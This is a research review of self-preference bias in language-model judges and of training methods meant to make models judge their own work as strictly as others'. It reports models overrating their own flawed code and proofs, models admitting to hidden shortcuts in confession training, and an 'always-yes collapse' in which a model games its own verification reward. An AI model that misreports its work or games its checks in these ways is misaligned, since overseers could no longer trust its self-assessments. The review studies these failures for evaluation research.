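Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by each other. Each model tended to prefer its own. The researchers could tell without human ratings that differences in quality didn't fully explain this, because the judges contradicted one another. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary in 65% of pairs with GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 55% of the same pairs, the two shares add up to 120%. If the judges agreed about quality, the shares would add up to 100%. At least one model must therefore be biased towards its own summaries, though the total doesn't show which.

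The researchers also tested self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own outputs from other texts. When asked which of two summaries it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove it.

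Alternatively, the training may have taught a habit. Both tests show two summaries and ask for a choice, so a model trained to pick its own summary in one test may also pick it in the other. That doesn't explain why versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship between the two scores. But any training that changes how decisively a model chooses between two texts could move both scores together. The choices also depended on the order of the summaries. When the researchers swapped it, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Most later studies therefore present every pair in both orders.

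### Human votes as a standard

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* brought in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. It defines the bias as a difference between two rates of agreement:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people pick own}) - P(\text{judge picks rival's} \mid \text{people pick rival's})$$

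GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. This 52-point gap, a measure of its bias toward its own answers, was the largest among eight models.

A fair judge can also get a high score on this measure. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so suppose it was better in 90% of them, and that people and a perfectly fair judge each identify the better answer 85% of the time, independently. Because the rival's answer is rarely better, most human votes for it are then mistakes. The fair judge agrees with 84% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 42% of the votes for the rival, which gives it a measured bias of 42 points. Human votes are evidence of quality, but when the model is strong, errors in those votes make even a fair judge appear to prefer its own answers.

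### Wrong answers and gold judgements

Questions with a known answer avoid the noise in human votes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judge models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own mathematics answers was mostly legitimate. When it preferred its own answer in a pair where exactly one was right, its answer was the right one 96.6% of the time.

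The model still chose its own answer in 86% of the pairs where that answer was the wrong one. The researchers call this harmful self-preference. It was generally more common in stronger models, although they also had fewer wrong answers to prefer.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues used a gold judgement, which combined the votes of three models from outside the comparison. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the share of wins a judge gives itself minus the share that the gold judgement gives it:

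$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b_J) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Here δ is the gap in quality between the two answers to prompt *x*, *b_J* is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ turns a gap into a probability of winning. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B, while the gold judgement gave it 54.5%. Its DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, which does not indicate self-preference even though it gave itself more than half the wins.

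The DBG score subtracts the gold judgement to remove the effect of quality, but this works only if the judge can tell good answers from bad. In comparisons with the same Llama model, the score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, to 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. This seemed to show that larger models are fairer, but a judge that voted by tossing a coin could score about the same as the small model. If the gold judgement gave a weak model 8% of the wins, the coin would give it 50%, for a DBG score of 42.

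### Another model's wrong answers as a baseline

In January 2026, researchers proposed a way to separate bias from incompetence. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than a reference answer. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference, and have the judge vote again:

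$$\Delta(x) = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)$$

The term $s_J$ is the probability that judge *J* votes for the first of the two answers listed. The answers come from the judge ($o_J$), the other model ($o_K$) and the reference ($o_R$). A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones votes for both losing answers equally often, so Δ is zero. Results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, show what this changes.

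| Weights (billions) | Votes for its own worse answer (%) | Votes for another model's worse answer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6 | 32.7 | +4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9 | 15.7 | +9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |

The smallest model votes essentially at random. Larger models vote for worse answers less often, including their own, but they improve more when the worse answer is another model's. Self-preference is therefore clearer in the better judges, which is the opposite of the trend with size in the DBG scores.

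In 37,448 comparisons that repeated the designs of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The effect disappeared in the summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. When GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries.

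The remaining effect varies more between judges than the figure of 10.4% suggests. A judge that votes for its own wrong answers less often than for others' counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that keep a large bias. On the mathematics problems, the average reduction was almost 99%, and seven of the 11 judges voted for their own wrong answers slightly less often than for others'. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own 20 points more often, though on only 20 questions. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, seven of the 11 judges had a significant self-preference, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 65 points to 23.

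Like the medical verifiers, a judge could get a positive Δ just by repeating its own mistake and voting for the answer that matches it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only other models' wrong answers that matched the judge's own. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones, so agreement probably does not explain all of the effect that remains after accounting for the baseline.

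The baseline also casts doubt on long reasoning as a proposed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before voting. With the baseline applied, reasoning helped some judges but seemed to make Qwen models more biased.

### Criteria that a program can check

A judge might favour itself less if it had precise criteria to apply. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. A program can check whether an output meets each criterion in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The researchers counted how often a judge passed criteria that an output had actually failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by its average rate for models from other families,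 so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at about 20. It wrongly passed 38% of the programming tests that its own code had failed (128 of 337), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. Most judges had a ratio clearly above 1 in programming, but Qwen3 235B's was 0.83. On the simpler instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so.

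GPT-5 was also the best programmer in the group, and its mistakes may have been harder to spot. The researchers therefore compared it with one strong rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B, so the difficulty of the tests explains part of the effect but far from all of it. GPT-5 may still pass its own code because it misreads the problem the same way when writing the code and when judging it. Unlike the check by Roytburg and colleagues, this comparison does not require the two programs to contain the same error.

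Self-preference also matters where criteria are less objective. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. The two Llama 4 models judged their own failures more harshly than other models' failures.

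### Ranking medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Eight models answered each question, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. The main measure of bias is the average rank the seven other models give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. A model therefore isn't counted as biased for ranking its own answer highly if the others rank it just as highly.

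On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places too high. The table gives the details, with ranks calculated from the published win rates. Its last column compares the 0-to-5 scores that the judges also gave.

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answer | Rank the others gave it | Places too high | Own score minus others' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
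| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Ansari and colleagues point out that the size of the bias doesn't follow answer quality, since Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers and had only the fourth-largest bias. However, Opus's bias could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average and it ranked them first nearly every time.

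Hiding the authors' names did not remove the bias. The judges ranked answers to 200 questions with the names shown and with them hidden, and the bias was 1.15 places with names and 1.24 without. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from the judges' affinity for their own kind of answer, not from knowing which answer is theirs. However, a judge could still recognise its own writing when the names are hidden.

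The judges may also have different criteria. A model that favors thorough medical answers will write them and rank them highly, including its own. This is still self-preference if thoroughness doesn't make the answers better, but determining whether it does requires a standard from outside the panel, such as a review by doctors, which the researchers had not yet finished.

### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

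Self-preference could make a model reluctant to change its own text. Guey and Bougault tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), using four mid-tier models from different families. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction from the IFEval benchmark, and the researchers offered an edit that the benchmark's checking program had confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, where the draft appeared as its own earlier turn. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

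Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the experiment found no sign that models reject valid fixes more often when the draft is their own, although it could have missed a small effect.

The choice of comparison models makes the result less certain. In all four families, models rejected between 14% and 18% of edits to their own drafts, but the comparison models rejected between 9% and 44%, depending on which model judged whose drafts. The average difference might have been positive with less strict comparison models. All of the edits were also good, so a model that accepts whatever a user proposes would do well.

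When authors rejected a fix, they nearly always cited a fault in the edit. For example, one objected that an edit would break a limerick's rhyme scheme. A classifier labelled 38 of the 39 rejections as citing a fault and one as a preference for the original. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because a model biased towards its own draft could also cite a fault in the edit.

The null result is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models' ratings of code were biased when the patch was in the model's own turn. To rate code, a model has to look for problems itself, whereas a proposed edit shows it the problem and a solution. Simulated pupils also readily abandoned wrong answers once a teacher objected.

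### Recognition, familiarity, style and length

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* attributes the bias to familiarity, measured by perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter. Most of the judges in the study favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and this preference was about as strong for another model's answers as for their own.

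Pombal and colleagues compared this explanation with recognition and length. They asked nine judges whether each output was their own and calculated the self-preference ratio separately for different groups of outputs. The figures for length include all 12 judges.

| Outputs compared | Simple instructions | Medical conversations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own outputs the judge recognised | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
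| Own outputs it did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Shortest quarter of own outputs | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of own outputs | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |

Recognition makes the clearest difference in programming, where judges favoured their own code only when they identified it as their own. But nobody controlled which code the judges recognised. A judge may be more likely to claim code that it rates as correct, so mistaking faulty code for correct code could lead it both to pass the code and to claim authorship.

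The perplexity figures suggest that familiarity is not the whole explanation, since judges still favoured their own code over other low-perplexity code. However, perplexity could still vary within such wide groups. Awuni and colleagues adjusted more finely, using the probability each judge assigned to each answer. Answers from a judge's own family were much more predictable to it, with average log probabilities corresponding to a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other families. Adjusting for this reduced the effect of family by 61%, though a significant part remained.

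The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. In an open-ended comparison, a judge can mistake text that reads as natural to it for better text. There is less room for this mistake when a program has failed a test. A model also tends to assign high probability to its own mistakes, not only to its own wording, so adjusting for perplexity removes some of the effect of shared mistakes along with the effect of style.

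Several experiments have changed style directly. In one, Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, and the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. Chae and colleagues had models judge selections of story ingredients, where writing style plays no part. When the selections had no labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than others', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for quality and for each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That average excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, but the effect was also not significant in an analysis that included them.

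The selections still differed from model to model, and a simple classifier identified which model had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges could therefore have recognised their own selections or favoured those that matched their taste, but on average they did neither. Wording is therefore a more likely source of self-preference than a shared idea of what makes a good story, at least for this task. However, Awuni and colleagues found that overall similarity between texts did not predict the judges' votes, though their measure may miss details such as lists and headings.

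Length affects how models judge all answers, including their own. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Yet models showed less self-preference when their answers to single questions were longer, and more when their conversations were longer. In the programming results, the longest outputs had by far the highest ratio, perhaps because long code is hard to check. Length probably makes judging less reliable in general, and how that affects self-preference depends on the task.

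### Ranking too high and still finding faults

Self-preference matters most when a judge has to choose between outputs. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more of it when judges compared two outputs than when they checked one output against criteria. Self-critique usually doesn't require such a choice, because a developer who wants to improve a draft needs to know what is wrong with it rather than how it ranks against other drafts.

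Suppose two answers have ten faults each, and a judge finds eight in the rival's answer and six in its own. It will unfairly rank its own answer higher, but a revision based on its critique would still remove six faults. The medical rankings include judges like this. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers slightly too high, but still between sixth and seventh out of eight, so it correctly judged most of the other answers to be better. GPT-5.6 Terra usually ranked its own answer first or second, but gave it a lower score than the other judges did. Terra may just score all answers strictly, but this still shows that a judge can prefer its own answer and mark it down.

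A model can also be impartial but a poor judge. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had no self-preference on AlpacaEval because it voted for the worse answer half of the time, no matter who had written it. It would have been useless as a critic of its own work or anyone else's.

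## Training a model to judge its own work as strictly as others' work

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to judge its own work accurately. When developers use reinforcement learning with an answer key, a wrong answer of 92 chairs earns no reward, whether the model says it is certain or says it may have made a carrying error. *FABSVer* (2026) summarises studies which found that models trained this way are often overconfident about their own output. If the missing reward causes this overconfidence, developers could make the argument's fourth and fifth premises true by also rewarding accurate self-judgement.

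### A generator that overrated its own proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek tried to train a model that writes mathematical proofs to judge its own work as strictly as others' work. An answer key is of little use for proofs, because many have no final number and a right number can follow from faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to score proofs and used its scores to reward a proof generator. When asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same reply, the generator tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Yet it could repair flaws the verifier pointed out. The researchers conclude that the generator did not evaluate its own work as rigorously as the verifier did.

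Both models judged the same proofs, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap. But the researchers had trained the verifier to judge proofs and had not yet rewarded the generator for doing so. They do not report how often the generator made false claims, and they did not have it judge another model's proofs under the same conditions. The generator may hold its own proofs to a lower standard, or it may judge all proofs badly.

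In the full training procedure, each generator starts as a copy of the verifier. If the observed generator also started this way, it could initially judge proofs, and either lost that skill while learning to write them or did not use it on its own.

### A verifier and a check on the verifier

To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The verifier learned to list the issues it found and then give a score *s′*. Its reward depended on how close it came to the mathematician's score *s*:

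$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This formula does not check the verifier's reasons. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Similarly, a tutor could be right to mark 17 × 6 = 92 wrong but teach the pupil something false by explaining that every multiple of 17 is odd.

The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier on mathematicians' scores for the verifier's analyses. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score based on invented flaws received little or no reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier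 had just been trained to get high scores from it, so the rise may overstate the real improvement.

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder for people to mark. Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used meta-verification to check any flaws it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported flaw held up, it got a 1. This procedure completely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

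*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar reward to train a verifier from a model with 35 billion weights. The final system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight independent checks, and it scored well above GPT-5.5 on proofs held back from training. But a good verifier does not by itself make the generator stricter about its own proofs.

### What an honest self-assessment earns

Shao and colleagues next had the generator write a proof followed by an analysis of that proof, in the verifier's format and under the same marking rules. They rewarded both parts:

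$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the generator's own score for it, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the self-analysis. The formula applies only if the reply has the right format. The table shows the generator's maximum reward, which requires a perfect self-analysis.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 0 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 1 |
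|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

A half-right proof earns a reward of 0.38. If the generator accurately scores the proof 0.5, it earns up to 0.24 more, for a total of 0.62, but if it scores the proof as perfect, it earns at most 0.12 more, for a total of 0.50. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the generator scores it 0, and nothing if the generator scores it 1. Underrating a proof also lowers the reward, since a perfect proof earns at most 0.88 if the generator scores it 0.5.

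A generator that admits the error in a half-right proof receives a reward of 0.62, but finding and fixing the error can raise the reward to 1, so the generator has an incentive to look for errors before it finishes. The bonus for honesty is too small to encourage bad proofs, because even a half-right proof with a false claim of perfection receives at least 0.38.

The reward does not train the generator to express doubt, though. Suppose the generator assigns a proof a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being half right. Leaving aside the quality of the analysis, claiming a score of 1 gives an average accuracy of 0.8, while claiming 0.5 gives 0.7. The generator therefore gets a higher reward on average by claiming the proof is perfect.

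The generator also learns the verifier's standard rather than a mathematician's. If the verifier misses a flaw, the generator gets the most reward by missing it too. Within that limit, the reward is a direct attempt to make the fifth premise true, because the generator gets more reward when it gives its own proof the score a separate judge would.

### Results from the system's verifier and from experts

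Some of the published gains for DeepSeekMath-V2 rely on scores from its own verifier. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition, the verifier scored DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. This comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was the only one of the three models trained to score well with that verifier.

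The same verifier scored proofs in a test of repeated refinement on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The generator received its previous proof and self-analysis and tried again, until it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Average scores rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. They also ran 32 separate series of attempts on each problem and picked the proof the generator had scored highest. These proofs scored much higher than the average one, so the generator could tell its better proofs from its worse ones, at least by the verifier's standard. As with the ratings of code patches, however, it could rank its proofs correctly and still score many of them too generously.

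For the hardest problems, one model wrote and checked all the proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each of them 64 times, and revised the best ones using the reported flaws. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians who graded the results found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

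It matters more for self-judgement that the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs for problems it had not fully solved, while its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks. This is good evidence that a model can learn to find serious faults in its own work on difficult problems. Shao and colleagues do not say how often the model missed such faults.

Part of the strictness comes from repetition. If each check has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, and the checks are independent, at least one of 64 will find it 99.9% of the time. The true figure would be lower because checks by one model miss some of the same flaws, but a search like this can be strict even if each check is lenient. The published prompt for checking also presents the proof as a solution to be marked. If the search used that prompt, the proof no longer appeared in the model's own turn. Other models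 had rated their code too generously when it appeared there.

DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore shows better answers and useful self-judgement, but not that the model judges its own proofs as strictly as those of others. The researchers never compared its scores for its own proofs with its scores for equally flawed proofs by others.

### Rewarding the report separately

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model to write a confession when asked for one after its answer. The confession reports whether the answer followed the model's instructions and where it fell short. Its reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model can admit to taking a shortcut without losing any reward the shortcut earned.

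DeepSeek's generator receives both rewards for a single reply, so it can use the problems it finds to improve the proof. A confession comes too late to improve the answer, but it can warn a user or a supervisor. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to confess and found that it often admitted faults that its answer had hidden or left out. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

Confessions work better for some faults than for others. A model that exploits a loophole to pass a coding test has the information it needs to report this, but a model that believes 17 × 6 is 92 can give an honest report and still leave out the error. The method improves what a model discloses about its own work, but the experiment did not test whether the model judges its own work and others' by the same standard.

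### Practice on other people's answers

DeepSeek and OpenAI both reward a model for judging its own work. If the argument in five premises were right, practice at judging others' work would be enough. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, came close to testing this by training base models only to critique others' answers. They took 50,000 questions, mostly on mathematics and science, with answers of mixed quality, and had GPT-4o critique each answer. They then trained the models to produce the critique from the question and answer.

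This made them better at solving problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 57.1%, compared with 50.4% after the best ordinary fine-tuning on answers. In these tests the model answered directly, without any critique.

Wang and colleagues also had the trained model critique its own answers and try again if it found an error. In the single-pass version, it did all this in one reply. In the two-stage version, it judged the answer in a separate step and could make up to eight attempts. The table shows accuracy on two of the benchmarks at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

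| Temperature | MATH: direct answer (%) | MATH: single-pass (%) | MATH: two-stage (%) | Minerva: direct answer (%) | Minerva: single-pass (%) | Minerva: two-stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| 0.3 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 37.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| 0.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 34.6 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons, though never by more than 2.5 points. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent standards. On a question about how many pairs someone can make from four bowls and four glasses, the model approved its own answer of 1 on one attempt and rejected its correct answer of 16 on another.

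A model that misses real errors and also invents false ones is an unreliable judge, which is a different fault from being lenient with itself. Wang and colleagues did not test the model's critiques of other models' answers, so it may never have learned to critique well. About 20% of the 50 GPT-4o critiques they inspected contained mistakes. Their method improved the model's answers, but they did not show that it applied a standard learned on others' work to its own.

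They also trained a version on critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own solutions. This version averaged 55.1%, slightly below the 57.1% for the version trained on critiques of solutions from elsewhere. Seeing critiques of its own kind of mistake therefore didn't help the model answer any better than seeing critiques of others' mistakes. Whether it would have improved self-critique is unknown.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, had more success in getting models to critique their own answers. They worked with two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The models' long reasoning included false starts and corrections, but this had not taught them to review a finished answer on request. Before training them further, the researchers asked them to critique their own solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The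 smaller model never produced an informative critique, and the larger one did so in only 8.5% of cases.

The new training set had only 1,730 examples, some of them ordinary solutions. In the rest, a stronger model answered a question, critiqued its answer after being told whether it was right, and revised the answer if it was wrong. The student models learned to write these critiques and revisions. In the tests, each student critiqued a summary of its own solution, without the working behind it, and tried again until it approved the answer or reached a limit.

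Practice reviewing a teacher's answers enabled both models to raise their accuracy on AIME 2024 by reviewing their own. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.3% without self-critique to 62.7% after one round and about 66.5% after further rounds. The larger model's accuracy rose from 77.7% to 79.8% after one round and then stopped improving.

Some of that gain may come from making a second attempt. The smaller model generated about 4,600 more tokens per problem in its first round of review. The researchers gave the original model a second attempt, which added 2 points, but they did not give the trained model a second attempt without a critique. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.7%, which is worse than guessing. Part of its large improvement there may come from answering in a form the scoring program could read.

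Xu and colleagues also do not report how often the critiques' verdicts were correct, either on the students' answers or on anyone else's. Double-Checker shows that learning to critique others' answers can help a model improve its own, but it measured whether the answers improved, not whether the model judged its own work as strictly as others' work.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one model to write answers and another to critique them. Both started from the same base model, but the researchers trained them separately and then froze the writer's weights. The critic judged only the writer's answers, in both training and testing, so the results provide no evidence about self-critique.

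Xi and colleagues tested which rewards make a critic accurate. They first rewarded the critic according to whether the author's revised answer was right. Two versions of this reward made the critic too cautious, and it left many wrong answers unchallenged. A third version gave 1 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This made the critic object too readily, and more right answers became wrong.

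They first rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, then for both correct verdicts and useful advice. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, this raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts to 82.8%, from 66.5% for a critic trained only on examples. The model writing the solutions solved 36.9% of the problems alone, 44.2% with the critic trained only on examples, and 48.6% with the new one. A reward for self-critique could go wrong in the same two directions, so it should probably also depend directly on whether the verdict is correct.

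### Practice on a model's own answers

Two experiments published in February 2026 trained models to judge their own answers, then tested them on other models' answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. An answer key determined which verdicts were right, and each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Training on problem-solving did not bring a corresponding improvement in self-judgement.

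The researchers then had every copy judge solutions by a model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Before training (%) | After training to solve (%) | After training to judge itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The two smaller models' skill at judging their own answers clearly carried over to judging another model's. In the largest model, training to solve problems helped almost as much as training to judge its own answers. The figures combine verdicts on right and wrong solutions, so they don't show whether the models became stricter or just more accurate.

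Training a model to judge itself also made its verdicts useful for choosing answers. The smallest model's final answer was normally the most common of its sampled answers. When Chen and colleagues also counted the model's own verdicts on those answers, the copy trained to judge itself improved by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of four benchmarks. The verdicts made little difference or lowered scores for the untrained copy and the copy trained to solve problems.

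Chen and colleagues' models trained only on judging solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, found a much smaller benefit with the same collection of training problems. Their Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.6% before reinforcement learning, 48.3% after training on critique, 56.7% after training on solving and 59.3% after training on both. One reason for the disagreement may be that Yang, Wang and colleagues started from base models, which had more to learn about solving problems, while Chen and colleagues started from models that had already gone through post-training.

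Yang and colleagues also tested critique on solutions from other Qwen2.5 models, half of them right and half wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model judged 73.8% of them correctly after training on critique alone and 78.6% after training on both tasks. When the researchers stopped pairing each right solution with a wrong one in the training data, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.9%.

A model can become a better critic in general and still be worse at judging its own work than others' work. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) compares how well models find errors in their own reasoning about audio recordings and in other models' reasoning. Some of the strongest critics did substantially worse on their own reasoning, while two models did better on theirs. These differences may not reflect leniency alone, since some models' errors may be harder to find than others'. Still, they show why a higher average critique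 score isn't enough to establish that a model judges its own work as strictly as others' work.

Whether the model judges its answer in a separate prompt or in the same conversation could matter too. Training methods described in *FABSVer* differ on this, with some using a separate prompt and others a follow-up turn. A model trained to judge its work only in separate prompts might still be too generous in follow-up turns, where Khullar and colleagues found that ratings of code were less accurate.

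These experiments omit the comparison most important to the argument. Researchers could train one copy of a model to judge its own answers and another to judge other models' answers, then have both copies judge both kinds. The test would need right and wrong answers to the same questions, so that a change in strictness would not be mistaken for a change in knowledge. If the copy trained on others' answers judged its own equally well, the standard would have carried over.

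### When a model's own verdicts are its reward

In all the reinforcement learning on mathematics above, an answer key or a separate verifier decided whether a verdict was right. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without either. They trained a model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". A verifier checked each requirement separately, and the reward was the share it approved, so a response that met two of the three requirements should earn two thirds.

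When the model verifies its own work, it can raise that reward to 1 by meeting the third requirement or by approving it without meeting it. Training can strengthen either behavior because the same weights write and judge the response. Without safeguards, the model's accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps while its measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues call this an "always-yes collapse". Their remedy includes training on examples with known verdicts and penalizing the model for approving requirements too freely.

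The generator in DeepSeekMath-V2 could not raise its reward this way, because a separate verifier set the score. But self-judgement without a reference does not always collapse. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, a model that learned from its own feedback and corrections went from solving 29.8% of problems to 39.4% over 20 rounds. Feedback from a separately trained verifier helped somewhat more, raising the share solved from 31.2% to 43.3%. These figures measure problem-solving, so they do not show that the model judged its own work strictly.

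### Giving up right answers too easily

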